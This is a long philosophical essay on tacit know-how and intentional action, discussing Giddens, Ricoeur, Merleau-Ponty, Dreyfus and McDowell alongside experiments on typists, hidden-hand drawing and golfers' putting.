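Two of Giddens's claims seem to conflict. He wrote that the vast bulk of what people know about how to go on is not directly accessible to their consciousness. He also wrote that competent people expect one another to "be able to explain most of what they do, if asked", and that this ability is the main test of competence in daily life. If both claims are true, people can explain most of what they do without direct access to most of what they know in doing it.

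The claims are about different things, which removes much of the conflict. A customer can explain that she is buying bread because her sister is coming to lunch, but she may be unable to explain how she knew it was her turn at the counter. Her explanation covers what she is doing and why, while the knowledge she may be unable to put into words is about how to do it.

The test is also easier than it looks because, as Giddens observed, people rarely ask for reasons unless conduct is puzzling or somebody seems to have failed at something. They don't ask why a man shook hands or why he stumbled, so the hardest questions seldom come up. If somebody did ask the man on the stairs why he stood exactly there, he would probably say "I don't know, that's just where you stand," and he would not seem incompetent. Perhaps competent people can explain most of what others *ask* them to explain, which is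 a weaker claim than the one Giddens made.

Giddens added in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique* (1984), the last chapter of his book, that people put their understanding of why they act into words only when others ask. Anscombe used the question "Why?" to distinguish intentional actions from others, whether or not anyone asks it. In Giddens's account, people do ask it on particular occasions, and the answer affects whether they continue to treat the person who gave it as competent.

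Giddens could be read as treating speech as a general capacity of the agent rather than a condition of each act. Much of what he wrote fits this reading. He described human beings as purposive agents who have reasons and can elaborate on them if asked, even if they then lie, which is a claim about people rather than particular acts. He also thought that someone can understand the grounds of an action without being able to state them, and his definition of "intentional" does not mention speech.

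But Giddens also wrote that people always know what they are doing "on the level of discursive consciousness under some description". The word "always" ties speech to the particular occasion again, since whatever an adult is doing, there must be something she could truly say about it. This resembles Davidson's modest condition, with the ability to speak added. The typist meets it easily, because throughout her letter she could say "I'm writing to the landlord", but she does have to be able to say something like this while she is typing.

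Infants are a problem for the other half of the reading. A baby who pulls a cloth to get a toy makes a difference to the world and seems to use what she knows about cloths. She satisfies Giddens's accounts of agency and intentional action though she can't speak, so speech can't be a capacity of every agent either. It seems better to say that for Giddens the ability to speak is part of being a competent member of a society, someone whom others hold to account. He thought that mastering "I", "me" and "you" is a key part of becoming competent in a language as a child. On this view people learn to represent themselves by talking with others, and can then do it for nearly anything they do, though they need not do it while they act.

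### Three objections

Theodore Schatzki, an American philosopher, drew on Wittgenstein to object in *Practices and Actions* (1997) that Giddens made practical understanding too intellectual. Giddens denied that people mostly follow rules they have put into words, but he still gave their understanding a content, as if they tacitly knew formulas that governed what they did. The number series illustrates the difficulty. Adding (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) to the formula leaves the first five terms unchanged, because one of the brackets is always zero, but changes the sixth from 41 to 161. Both formulas fit everything the learner has seen. If our only reason for thinking he tacitly knows the simple one is that he says 41, his knowing it can't also explain why he says 41.

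Giddens had drawn a similar lesson from Wittgenstein. He held that rules are procedures people apply, and that a verbal formula only interprets them. He can therefore say that practical consciousness is just the ability to go on, with no hidden formula behind it. That reply is fair, but it means that practical consciousness explains less. The man on the stairs knows how to greet his neighbour and also how to snub her. His know-how explains why he would do either well, but something else has to explain why he greets her. Schatzki looked for that explanation in what it makes sense to a person to do, given her ends and what matters to her.

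In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Stephen Turner asked why we should suppose that tacit knowledge is shared at all. Two typists may produce identical letters, one using ten fingers and the other four, and nobody would infer from the letters that they have the same skill. Turner thought that social theorists constantly make this kind of inference when they see people behave alike and credit them with shared hidden knowledge. He added that nobody has explained how the same hidden knowledge could pass from one person to another. A learner cannot copy what is in her teacher's head. She watches performances, tries things, gets corrections and forms whatever habits will satisfy the people around her. Turner concluded that individual habits, and the similar experiences that produce them, are enough to explain why people behave alike.

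This is a strong argument against treating tacit knowledge as something a society possesses beyond what its members have, as Harry Collins treats some of it. It is less of a problem for Giddens, because he placed what guides people's conduct in their memories, and his account could work with habits that fit together well enough for people to recognise and correct each other's conduct. Garfinkel's student and the irritated acquaintance may have learned in quite different ways what "How are you?" calls for. Turner would still object to Giddens's phrase "mutual knowledge", perhaps rightly. But the typist's know-how helps her write on purpose whether or not anyone else has the same know-how. Turner's doubt matters more for explanations, because "That's just how you do it" is a satisfying answer only if the listener does it that way too.

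Blunden (2026), in *Anthony Giddens' Critique of Structuralism*, objects from the perspective of activity theory, a school of psychology that goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He complains that Giddens defined practical consciousness mainly by what it is not, so that it covers anything that guides behaviour without being discursive, whatever its origin. Blunden would separate the practical intelligence that babies develop by handling objects and their own bodies from what activity theorists call operations. An operation is a part of a larger action that runs without conscious awareness, though it may once have taken effort and attention, as with tying a shoelace. It returns to conscious control when something goes wrong. For example, a walker steps over a kerb without thinking, but attends closely to her feet if she trips.

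The distinction between operations and practical intelligence affects what people can put into words. A typist who learned from a chart once knew in words where the g was, and she might recover that knowledge, but nobody ever told her how to reach for things. Giddens's claim that there is no bar between the practical and the discursive is therefore more plausible for operations than for practical intelligence. Blunden's account of how people acquire these abilities is not entirely consistent. He says that people at first need conscious effort to use a word or gesture well, but also that they learn everyday language and how to read faces spontaneously. The second claim seems right about the grammar of a first language, which children use long before anyone could explain it to them.

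Blunden also doubts that talking simply reveals practical consciousness, because a person who gives her reasons interprets it rather than reproducing it faithfully, and she transforms her reasoning by putting it into words. Giddens conceded much of this when he noted that the reasons people offer may differ from those that actually guide their conduct. If so, "no bar" can mean only that nothing prevents people from describing what they practically know, not that their descriptions are accurate.

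Giddens and Blunden disagree most sharply about routine. Giddens held that routine is the main form of daily activity and that people keep to it partly because it limits anxiety and gives them a sense of "ontological security", a trust that the world and other people will go on as before. Blunden finds it psychologically untenable to call routines unmotivated. He thinks a routine is a series of distinct actions, each with its own goal. In an example he borrows from the theatre director Konstantin Stanislavski, a man on his way home looks in a shop window and crosses the road. Going home is the "channel" that motivates the whole series, and each smaller action also has a particular motive.

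Giddens is closer to Blunden's view than Blunden suggests, because he said that motives supply the overall plans within which people act, and going home is such a plan. They still disagree about crossing the road, which Blunden treats as a unit with a goal before anyone describes it, while Giddens thinks it becomes a unit when somebody describes it. Blunden seems to be right, because if the man finds the far pavement fenced off, he knows what he has failed to do. Giddens could answer that the fence made him attend to the crossing, but it would hardly have been an obstacle if he had not already been trying to get across.

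### Nested purposes or a continuous flow

Ricoeur would have agreed with Blunden about the road. In *Ricœur et Giddens*, Wolff (2014) calls Ricoeur's nesting of small actions in practices and life plans *enchâssement*, or embedding, and contrasts it with Giddens's *flux*, or flow. Wolff had to construct the exchange between the two himself, because Ricoeur seems to have written about social action with little regard for English-language social theory, and Giddens cited him rarely and briefly.

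Giddens and Ricoeur both put action at the centre of their theories and regard agents as more or less competent. Both also understand the power to act as an ability, so Ricoeur's "I can" is close to Giddens's capability of making a difference. They agree that human action already has a meaning for the people involved before anyone studies it. To describe a greeting, for example, a sociologist has to know what the people greeting each other know.

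Neither Giddens nor Ricoeur thinks that an agent can interpret herself except through what she does. For Giddens, the word "I" has no content of its own. In a passage Wolff quotes, he wrote that "the 'I' has no image, as the self does", and described the self as the ways in which an agent recalls "what" is at the origin of her action. Wolff sees a family resemblance to Ricoeur, but finds Giddens's thinking on the point far from sufficiently developed. Giddens's "what" also fits the comparison poorly, because Ricoeur wanted to bring back the "who".

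Wolff thinks Ricoeur made action too purposive. Embedding suits a farmer or a violinist, whose small actions add up to a practice that has a place in her life, but not sweatshop workers, who perform fragments of a practice all day. It also explains little about an unemployed man in despair or a child at play. Wolff grants that Ricoeur's scheme is more flexible than it sounds, because life plans are vague and people's ideals shift. But that raises the question of what keeps daily life steady when its highest purposes are so vague.

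Wolff proposes adding Giddens's description of action as a flow to Ricoeur's account of the capable human being. On the resulting view, purposes enter conduct gradually, as people modify parts of the flow to get something done, rather than organising all of it from the outset. Routine keeps people steady. Wolff points out that "routine" can mean either a mechanical, habitual movement or a sequence of steps towards a result, such as a safety check. The second kind already has a purpose, so only the first can steady people whose purposes are unclear.

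Wolff also suggests how monitoring works, which Giddens left vague. Competent action constantly meets disturbances, from a faint resistance to a serious shock. These turn the agent's attention back to what she is doing, and a bad enough one makes her judge whether to do something else. Wolff thinks this happens often enough for monitoring to accompany action, although with interruptions. The suggestion fits attention well, but monitoring probably has to be more continuous. Someone walking downstairs adjusts her balance at every step, and if she kept no track of her movements between disturbances, it is hard to see how she would notice the next one.

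Wolff claims that Ricoeur's account would lose nothing essential in the operation, but there is some reason to doubt this. Giddens described daily life as "a flow of intentional action", and he defined an act as intentional only if the agent uses what she knows to achieve something. A stretch of the flow that had no purpose yet would therefore not be intentional. So if daily life is a flow of intentional action, it has purposes in it from the start, and Giddens is closer to Ricoeur than the contrast between flow and embedding suggests.

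Wolff also drew mainly on Ricoeur's work from 1990 onwards. In Ricoeur's 1950 book, the pianist's fingers serve the performance without having aims of their own, which already allows for much conduct that nobody has arranged step by step. Adding Giddens's practical consciousness does improve on Ricoeur at one point. Nobody forms a project of standing at the right distance on the stairs, and it would be artificial to say that the man stands there for the sake of a life plan. Ricoeur starts from decisions and has to explain this kind of conduct through habit, whereas Giddens starts from the conduct itself.

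### Driving without noticing

A woman has driven to work along the same road for six years. One day she parks and realises that she remembers nothing of the last ten minutes, because she was thinking about a quarrel with her brother. In those ten minutes she kept to her lane, slowed down behind a bus and stopped at a red light. The philosopher David Armstrong used a similar case, a long-distance lorry driver who suddenly "comes to", to argue that people can perceive things without being conscious that they are perceiving them. Did the woman stop at the light intentionally?

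On Giddens's account she did. She was monitoring the road and the other drivers, and she expected them to be monitoring her. She knew what a red light requires and what tends to happen to people who ignore one, and she used that knowledge when she braked, without having to think about herself.

Whether the driver can explain the stop depends on when somebody asks. If a passenger had asked at the time, she would have answered at once. When a colleague asks later in the car park, she says "I suppose there was a red light", which he could have guessed himself. Forgetting the stop later does not change how she made it, so it seems sensible to require only that she could have explained it while she was stopping. Even then, the passenger's question is an imperfect test, because it may have made her properly notice the light for the first time. Her prompt answer would then not show what she knew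 a second earlier.

Ricoeur would begin with the drive as a whole. If asked what she was doing, she would have said that she was going to work. Braking was part of how her body carried this out, and it needed no separate decision or purpose. The drive was hers throughout, and she can say "I drove here" without having to infer who drove. He would probably have worried about her more than Giddens would, because he thought that habits that run while a person's attention is elsewhere are becoming rigid.

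Now suppose it is Saturday and she is driving to her sister's house, which lies beyond the junction where she usually turns off for work. She turns off, drives a mile towards the office and says "What am I doing?" By Giddens's test the turn was certainly her doing, because she could have driven straight on. It is harder to say whether his definition makes it intentional. She used her practical knowledge of the road in a way that would have got her to work, but she was not trying to get there. We could not tell from the flow of monitored conduct alone that the turn was a mistake, because it was as competent as the rest of her driving.

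The turn was a mistake because she was going to her sister's. Ricoeur can say this directly, because in his view the turn should have served the journey and did not. Giddens can also say it, but only by appealing to the overall plans that he thought motives supply, and these plans are purposes made up of smaller actions.

Giddens can explain an ordinary Tuesday drive to work more easily than Ricoeur can. The driver did not decide that morning to go to work, and if her job has come to mean little to her, the drive may not be part of a life plan either. Ricoeur could trace the drive to her decision six years ago to take the job, and attribute her choice of road to habit, but he would still have to find some need that the drive satisfies. Giddens could say that driving to work is what she does on Tuesdays, and that she would feel uneasy if she stayed at home.

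## Skilled action without thought: Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus and McDowell

Giddens would explain a driver's absent-minded braking by what she knows about red lights, and Ricoeur by the journey she has set out on. Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Hubert Dreyfus tried to describe such actions without appealing to either knowledge or a plan. Merleau-Ponty thought that the body is directed at things to be reached, used or dealt with before the person thinks about them. He called this directedness motor intentionality. Dreyfus built a theory of expertise on it, and John McDowell's reply began a long argument about whether skilled people have their minds on what they do.

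### The patient who could not point

Johann Schneider was a 24-year-old miner serving in the German army in June 1915 when splinters from an exploding mine hit him in the back of the head. The next year he became a patient of the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein in Frankfurt. They diagnosed him with visual agnosia, an inability to recognise things by sight in someone whose eyes work fairly well.

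Merleau-Ponty was more interested in how Schneider moved. Sean Kelly's *Merleau-Ponty on the Body* quotes the passage from *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) in which a mosquito stings the patient and his hand goes quickly to the spot, though he cannot point to a part of his body when told to. Schneider could also take out a handkerchief and blow his nose, usually even with his eyes closed. Drawing a circle in the air was much harder for him, as Jensen (2009) explains in *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider*. He set his whole body moving, narrowed the movement to his arm, and waved it about until he felt it begin to curve correctly. Then he finished the circle at once. Goldstein called everyday movements like blowing one's nose "concrete" and isolated movements made on request "abstract".

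Merleau-Ponty used the case against what he called intellectualism, here a theory of movement rather than of knowing how. According to this theory, an intentional movement consists of a thought that represents what is to be done and a physical movement that the thought sets off. Jensen finds two arguments against it in Merleau-Ponty's text:

- Schneider's hand finds the bite. If it did so because he represented where the bite was, he should be able to use the same representation to point, and he can't. So people can reach for something without representing its location.
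- Schneider understands what a circle is, since he recognises the right movement when he happens on it, and his arm is able to make one. He still can't simply draw it. So a thought and a working arm are not enough for normal action.

Merleau-Ponty said that in the second case Schneider lacks motor intentionality, a bodily anticipation of the result that is neither a thought nor a reflex. But in the first argument he had described Schneider's reaching in almost the same terms. Richard Zaner noticed in 1964 that Merleau-Ponty seemed to say Schneider had both kept and lost this capacity. Kelly follows the first argument and treats Schneider's grasping as pure motor intentionality. Jensen prefers the second, on which Schneider has only a damaged version of what healthy people have. That seems wiser, because what remains after an injury may be a way of coping with the damage rather than a normal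 ability that the injury has revealed.

Merleau-Ponty also misread his source. He quoted a first-person description of movements that seem to follow from the situation with hardly any sense of voluntary initiative, and attributed it to Schneider. Jensen checked the original and found that Goldstein was describing how a healthy person experiences everyday routine. Merleau-Ponty had left out a clause where Goldstein says he does become aware of his initiative when he explicitly focuses on it.

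Some scientists distrust the whole case. Georg Goldenberg attributed it to researchers who were too attached to their theory and a patient eager to please them, and two neurologists who examined Schneider in the 1940s could not confirm the earlier findings. Jensen replies that Schneider may have recovered by then. He had been running a grocery shop since 1932, and after the war his village elected him mayor. Later patients with similar problems have also developed tracing movements like his without prompting, so he probably did not invent them for his doctors.

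Even if the reports are accurate, the first argument proves less than Merleau-Ponty wanted. José Luis Bermúdez suggests that people represent places on their own bodies in two ways, one for grasping and another for pointing. If so, Schneider could have lost only the second. A representation would still guide his hand, but it would not be a thought he could express.

Schneider's impairment also left his self-knowledge largely intact. When asked, he could take out a match and light a lamp much as anyone would, so he presumably knew that he was lighting a lamp. He lacked a way of locating his hand or his nose when no task involved it. Čapek, who can find the letter b only by typing a word that contains it, has a mild version of the same problem.

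### Dreyfus on expertise

Dreyfus thought that healthy adults mostly act as Merleau-Ponty described, and that experts do so at their best. He called this absorbed coping. White explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus saw such coping, rather than deliberation, as the central case of human intelligence and agency. A learner follows rules and checks herself against them, but as she gains experience she stops needing them. In "Intelligence without Representation", Dreyfus argued that her body stores what she has learned as dispositions to respond to situations rather than as representations in her mind.

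A skilled agent responds to what Dreyfus called solicitations, which he distinguished from affordances. A door affords going out to anyone of the right size and abilities, whether or not they want to leave. When the agent gets up to leave, her hand is drawn into the shape of the doorknob. That pull is a solicitation, and it exists only as part of what she is doing. She doesn't need to see the knob *as* a knob, represent turning it as her goal, or think of herself as the one turning it. She feels a kind of tension when her body is badly placed for what she is doing, and moves to relieve it.

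In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) drew on Jean-Paul Sartre to argue that a fully absorbed person needs no awareness of herself, "even in some minimal way". Sartre wrote that when he runs after a streetcar there is no "I" in his experience, only the streetcar to be caught, and that the "I" appears when he reflects afterwards. For Dreyfus, the absorbed person only has to be able to start paying attention if her brain signals that something is going wrong. He still thought that her coping was her own and that she was responsible for it, because she could break it off, a condition similar to Giddens's test for agency.

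Dreyfus also argued in *The return of the myth of the mental (2007)* that monitoring oneself reduces an expert's performance to competence at best, though he allowed that it is invaluable for learning, being coached and solving problems. He reasoned that if an expert had been monitoring herself all along, paying attention to what she was doing should make no difference.

Two of Dreyfus's best-known examples come from chess and baseball. He argues that players in lightning chess have too little time to think out their moves. He once heard a grandmaster say that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes goes out and makes a move before he has taken in the position. Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman, became unable to make the easy throw to first base. Dreyfus said that Knoblauch had started thinking about how he threw.

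Neither example is good evidence. The first is one player's recollection of what sometimes happens to him, and a player in a hurry is badly placed to notice what he is thinking. Knoblauch certainly had trouble, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Shortstop Psychology* lists him with several others who had the "yips", such as Steve Sax, who committed 30 errors in 1983. But "yips" only names the problem and doesn't explain its cause. The philosopher Barbara Montero points out that Knoblauch did not blame thinking. A player whose throws had begun to miss would probably start thinking about them, so the thinking may have come second. One player's story can't show whether the thinking caused the bad throws or followed them, but researchers can separate these possibilities in the laboratory by telling players what to attend to.

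### McDowell's reply

The argument began in 2005, when Dreyfus accused McDowell of believing in the "Myth of the Mental" in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. McDowell had argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that concepts shape human perception throughout. The two debated at another meeting in 2006 and published two papers each in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007. Joseph Schear then collected new essays by both men and about a dozen others in *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* (2013).

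McDowell accepted that people often act in flow, but denied that such action falls outside reason. When Knoblauch was playing well, he may not have attended to his throw, but he knew that he was throwing to first base and that he was doing so to get a runner out. A chess master can likewise explain a move he made while absorbed in the game. For McDowell, this is enough to make the act conceptual and the agent's own. Adapting a remark of Kant's about thought, he said that "in action there must always be an 'I do'". He meant that the agent can answer "Who is doing this?" throughout because she is the one acting, without having to keep telling herself so. This view is close to Anscombe's, and it requires that the agent be able to explain her action when asked, but not that she explicitly represent herself.

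McDowell also had a better diagnosis of Knoblauch than Dreyfus did. A player who tries to control the angle of his elbow turns part of the throw into a separate action, which could well ruin the throw. Knowing that he is throwing to first base does not interfere in this way. Dreyfus said he found this convincing, but still worried that ordinary self-monitoring, even noticing that things were going well, could break the flow.

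Dreyfus made other concessions. He had first assumed that concepts must be general, so that a person responding to the details of a situation could not be using them. McDowell answered that concepts, as he understood them, are specific to the situation. Dreyfus accepted the correction and illustrated it with Heidegger's example of someone noticing that a hammer is too heavy for the job. Dreyfus then assumed that McDowell thought of the mind as detached from bodily life, and McDowell replied that this was the very idea he opposed. By the end of the exchange, Dreyfus was objecting mainly to the "I do".

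### What still divides them

Whether absorbed skilled action is conceptual depends largely on what "conceptual" means. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, notes that McDowell sometimes ties concepts to critical reflection, but the absorbed typist is not reflecting critically. At other times he requires much less. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schear's volume, *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, takes him to mean that the content of an experience is conceptual if the person could take it up in a judgment. For example, someone who sees a shade of blue that has no name can still remember it and think "the curtains were *that* colour".

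On this second definition, the typist's letter and the sentence about Monday are both plainly conceptual. The disagreement is about the finer adjustments that make a performance skilful. The reviewer objects that "I was trying to get him out" is banal. It would be true whether the throw was good or bad, and it doesn't explain why Knoblauch released the ball when he did. Schear develops the point by arguing that reasons require objects that a person can pick out and return to in thought, and that Dreyfus's field of pulls and pushes contains none.

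That is probably true of some adjustments but not of others. A violinist who has no words for the pressure of her bow may still be able to say "a little more than that", play the note again and hear the difference. She can pick the pressure out, remember it and correct it, so it satisfies McDowell's looser definition. Players who believe they watch the ball all the way are mistaken about how their eyes move, so their eye movements do not satisfy it. McDowell could say that these movements are not part of the players' experience. This would save his claim about experience, but it would also mean that something outside the reach of the players' reasons guides much of their action.

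Dreyfus and McDowell also disagree about whether the ability to say "I am doing this" is at work when nobody is using it. Dreyfus called it a category mistake to say that it is, because people exercise a capacity on particular occasions and it does not "pervade" the times in between. But a reader who can't help reading an advertisement sees words rather than mere shapes, so her ability affects what she sees without her deciding to use it. A person's ability to describe her actions might similarly affect how she acts. The example shows only that this is possible, and Dreyfus was right that McDowell needed an argument that it *always* happens. Ward's *Transformative Embodied Cognition* describes the choice as one between "additive" views, on which reason is added to bodily skills without changing them, and "transformative" views, on which becoming rational changes those skills.

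Zahavi thinks that McDowell and Dreyfus both make the mistake of assuming that a mind must have concepts. This leads McDowell to conclude that absorbed coping involves concepts, and Dreyfus to conclude that it is mindless. Dreyfus even compared Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. The comparison is awkward because Kenneth Parks was acquitted of murder on the grounds that he was sleepwalking and so did not act voluntarily. Zahavi also asks how Dreyfus could describe what absorbed coping is like if it involves no experience. McDowell's view has difficulty accounting for infants. He wrote that a human being acquires the capacity to "think and act intentionally" by being brought into a language, which implies that a baby who pulls a cloth to get a toy is not yet acting intentionally.

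Zahavi proposes that a person absorbed in a task experiences it as her own without using any concept of herself, and that babies and many animals do too. This is the implicit self-relation from the scheme above. It fits the typist better than either alternative. Her experience cannot settle the matter, though, because she would have to reflect on it to report it, and reflection may add the "I". Dreyfus admitted that Heidegger, whom he usually counted as an ally, had written of a "cognizance of itself" that accompanies everything people do.

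### Experts who think

Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes the view, shared by Dreyfus and McDowell, that people at the height of their skill are not thinking about what they are doing. In Schear's volume she reports that dancers deliberate during a performance about how to respond to the music, and give themselves instructions such as a whispered "stretch-lift-whoosh". They also keep trying to improve, which is hard to do without noticing how they are doing. She finds that a dancer who performs automatically gives a flat performance.

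Montero (2011), in *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, concedes that Dreyfus never denied that chess players think. He held that their thinking rests on an intuitive perception of the board that has nothing to do with reasons. She replies that even this intuition is rational "through and through". Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues that players deliberate consciously even when each has one minute for the whole game. She relies partly on players' reports and on two studies of her own, which she describes as small.

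Her evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the grandmaster's story, since dancers who like to talk about their thinking may not be typical. Still, Dreyfus made a general claim about experts, which a few clear exceptions are enough to refute. The reviewer of Schear's volume cites some further support from research in which very experienced pilots analysed a situation more than pilots with less experience did, which helped them respond quickly to problems.

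None of this supports the view that intentional action *requires* explicit self-representation. A dancer who whispers "whoosh" is thinking about the quality of a leap and need not think "I am leaping". Montero also distinguishes elite skills from everyday ones. People rarely try to improve how they open doors, and this, more than mastery, may be why they do it without thinking.

### Coping among other people

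A man who stops at the usual distance from his neighbour on the stairs is coping in Dreyfus's sense. If he stands too close, he feels the tension and steps back. But the right distance depends on where he grew up, and his neighbour would notice if he got it wrong. Joseph Rouse, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dreyfus, thinks coping is full of standards like this one. His *Coping with Intentionality* sets out Dreyfus's account and treats three of its claims as separate and open to rejection: that coping is tacit, that it is free of theory, and that it is not social.

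Rouse keeps the idea that coping is directed at things in a particular way and can go right or wrong. Someone reaches for a cup as something to sip from, which makes sense because drinking coffee has a place in her day. Her grip does not have to match a result specified in advance. A cyclist on rough ground succeeds by continually adjusting to it, and could not have said beforehand what each adjustment would be. Rouse adds that coping requires its object to actually be there. A person can think about a light switch that isn't there, but someone who reaches for one just gropes at the wall.

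Rouse draws on the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault to explain how bodies acquire these abilities. For example, drill instructors teach a recruit to handle a rifle by breaking a gesture into small parts and matching each to a part of the rifle. The recruit becomes competent only when the parts merge into one movement that he can adapt. By then his body has absorbed other people's standards, although he may experience the movement as simply what handling the rifle requires.

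This makes it important to be able to question what feels natural. O'Connor objects in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest* that Dreyfus puts absorbed action outside the realm of reasons, so that nobody can ask whether a person is acting for the wrong reasons. An experienced interviewer, for example, might warm to candidates who talk the way he does. He responds smoothly and feels no tension, yet we would want to ask why he leaned forward for one candidate and looked at his watch for another.

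Rouse thinks that Dreyfus and McDowell can largely agree because, on his reading, they ask different questions. McDowell asks whether we can properly hold an act to rational standards, while Dreyfus asks whether concepts are at work in producing it. A chess player's move can be judged by the rules and aims of chess even if he could never describe the patterns he saw. Sachs (2014), in a review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, finds this the most promising approach, especially because Rouse also treats understanding a concept as itself a practical skill. But Rouse's reading leaves out the dispute over how much an expert could explain. Two people can agree that a move was a blunder and still disagree about whether the player had access to what made him play it.

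### Directed at something, or done on purpose

Coping is directed at something and can fail, so it has intentionality in the philosophers' broad sense, but it may not be intentional in the sense of being done on purpose. A woman standing in a queue keeps her balance with small shifts of weight, which the philosopher Samuel Todes counted among the body's skills. If someone asked why she had just shifted to her left foot, she would probably say that she didn't know she had. In a gallery, she backs away from a large painting until she can see it properly. If asked why, she would say "To see it better", though no such thought was in her mind. By Anscombe's test only the second movement is intentional, yet Dreyfus could describe both as a body relieving a tension.

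Whether coping without a representation of a goal is intentional depends on what it is supposed to lack. If it lacks only an occurrent thought of the goal, it can be as intentional as anything people do. If the movement serves nothing the person is trying to do, it seems to be directed only in a weaker sense, like the shifts of weight. Dreyfus came close to accepting this when he wrote that there is always an "I" who plans and starts the overall action, such as eating dinner or going for a walk, and that only the activity contributing to it lacks an "I".

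He needs that overall action to explain mistakes. The woman who turns off towards her office on a Saturday feels no tension and notices nothing wrong until a mile later. Solicitations explain well why she turned, but they don't explain why the turn was wrong.

The grandmaster's case is harder. He is playing chess on purpose and trying to win, but suppose his arm puts a rook on a strong square before he has taken in the position. If he can say afterwards only that his arm went there, it is doubtful that he chose that square on purpose. If he says "It pins the knight", we would still have to find out whether that was his reason for the move or something he worked out afterwards by looking at the board, as a spectator could.

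## What experiments show about skill and habit

Typists are easier to study than the grandmaster because experimenters can record every key a typist presses and compare that record with what the typist reports doing.

### What typists can say about their typing

In a 2010 experiment by the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, skilled typists copied words on a computer that secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. When Logan and Crump asked which words they had got right, the typists mostly went by the screen, taking credit for the computer's corrections and blame for its mistakes. Their typing speed, however, depended on the keys they had actually hit. They slowed down after hitting a wrong key, even if the screen showed the right letter, and did not slow down after an inserted mistake.

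Science News' *The fingers don’t lie* quotes Logan as saying that "the fingers knew the truth". In other words, some process in the typist registers a wrong keystroke, but she does not draw on it when she reports her errors. Logan and Crump proposed that typing involves two loops. The outer loop selects words and checks them on the screen, while the inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks those by feel. The self-reports in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* suggest that the inner loop is less finely tuned in people who type in their own style than in ten-finger typists, though proficiency matters too. The gap between typists' reports and their typing speed may therefore be larger in some typists than in others.

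The experiment shows a limit to what Anscombe's knowledge without observation can cover. A typist knows that she is typing "begin" without looking at the screen. But she looks to find out whether she has typed it correctly, and the screen can mislead her about what her fingers did. Her slowing after a wrong keystroke does not show that she had an implicit sense of that keystroke as her own, because a process might check keystrokes without her experiencing anything. She also accepts as her own some mistakes that the computer made. It seems more likely that she experiences the typing as hers than that she experiences each keystroke as hers.

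Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, asked skilled typists to fill in the letters on a blank paper keyboard. The typists put 57 per cent of the letters in the right place, although they hit the right key 94 per cent of the time when typing. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent when the experimenters asked about one key at a time. Random placement would get about one of the 26 letters right, so the typists do have explicit knowledge of the layout, but it is patchy.

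Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) reports that novices do not appear to learn the key locations in the first place. These typists may therefore never have known the layout, whereas Blunden's account of operations would suggest that they once knew it and have forgotten it. If they never knew it, much of their know-how was never in words, even while they were acquiring it. A learner who finds each key on a chart may be an exception, or she may stop consulting the chart before she has memorised it.

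Typing can also help people say where the keys are. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), Liu, Crump and Logan had typists judge the direction of one letter from another on the keyboard. Typists who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or those who typed the two letters first. Čapek also finds the letter b by typing it. He can answer a question about his skill only by exercising it and noticing what he does, which is observation in Anscombe's sense.

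These results concern the parts of an action. They suggest that people's ability to explain what they are doing ends somewhere between the level of words and the level of finger movements. None of the experimenters asked the typists what they were doing overall, which anyone filling in a blank keyboard could have answered at once.

### Corrections that people do not notice

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects*, had 13 people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, and the participants moved their hands the other way, so that the line they saw came out straight. When asked afterwards where their hands had gone, the participants grossly underestimated the deviation,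 and nine of them got even its direction wrong.

In a second session, the participants closed their eyes and drew a line to show how they thought their hand had moved. They again did poorly, so difficulty putting the movement into words could not fully explain their earlier errors. Their corrections were tacit in the sense of being unconscious.

People do notice larger disturbances. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking task in which participants could not tell a rotation of 20 degrees from no rotation, though it changed how they moved. They noticed a rotation of 60 degrees, and only this larger rotation continued to affect their movements after the experimenters removed it partway through. So noticed and unnoticed corrections may differ in kind, not only in size.

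Umberto Castiello and his colleagues found that people became aware of a target's unexpected jump more than 200 milliseconds after they had started to correct their reach. This supports the doubt about Wolff's suggestion that agents monitor their actions when a disturbance turns their attention back to what they are doing. These participants were already tracking their movements closely enough to correct them before they noticed the disturbance, if they noticed it at all.

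People may have more access to such corrections than their answers suggest. In later experiments of this type, participants also rated their confidence, and their ratings varied with how far the cursor had deviated, even when they said they had noticed nothing wrong. A yes-or-no question can miss a faint sense that something was off.

The hidden-hand experiment is an awkward case for any theory that identifies intentional action with controlled action. Someone who draws a straight line on the screen does so intentionally and knows it. If the computer tilts the line to the right, she moves her hand to the left, which serves her aim so exactly that it can hardly be an accident. But if asked why she moved to the left, she could sincerely reply that she didn't know she had. The leftward movement is therefore not intentional under that description by Anscombe's test, although it is carefully controlled.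 Her action still meets Davidson's modest condition, because she knows what she is doing under the description "drawing a straight line".

### Golfers who attend to their swing

Sian Beilock and her colleagues tested whether attending to a skilled movement harms it. In experiments published in 2002 and 2004, golfers putted while attending to their swing and saying a word aloud at a set point in it, or while listening for a particular tone among others. Novices putted better when they attended to the swing, while experienced golfers putted better when they listened for the tone. In the 2004 experiments, novices also putted worse when they had to hurry, but experts did not.

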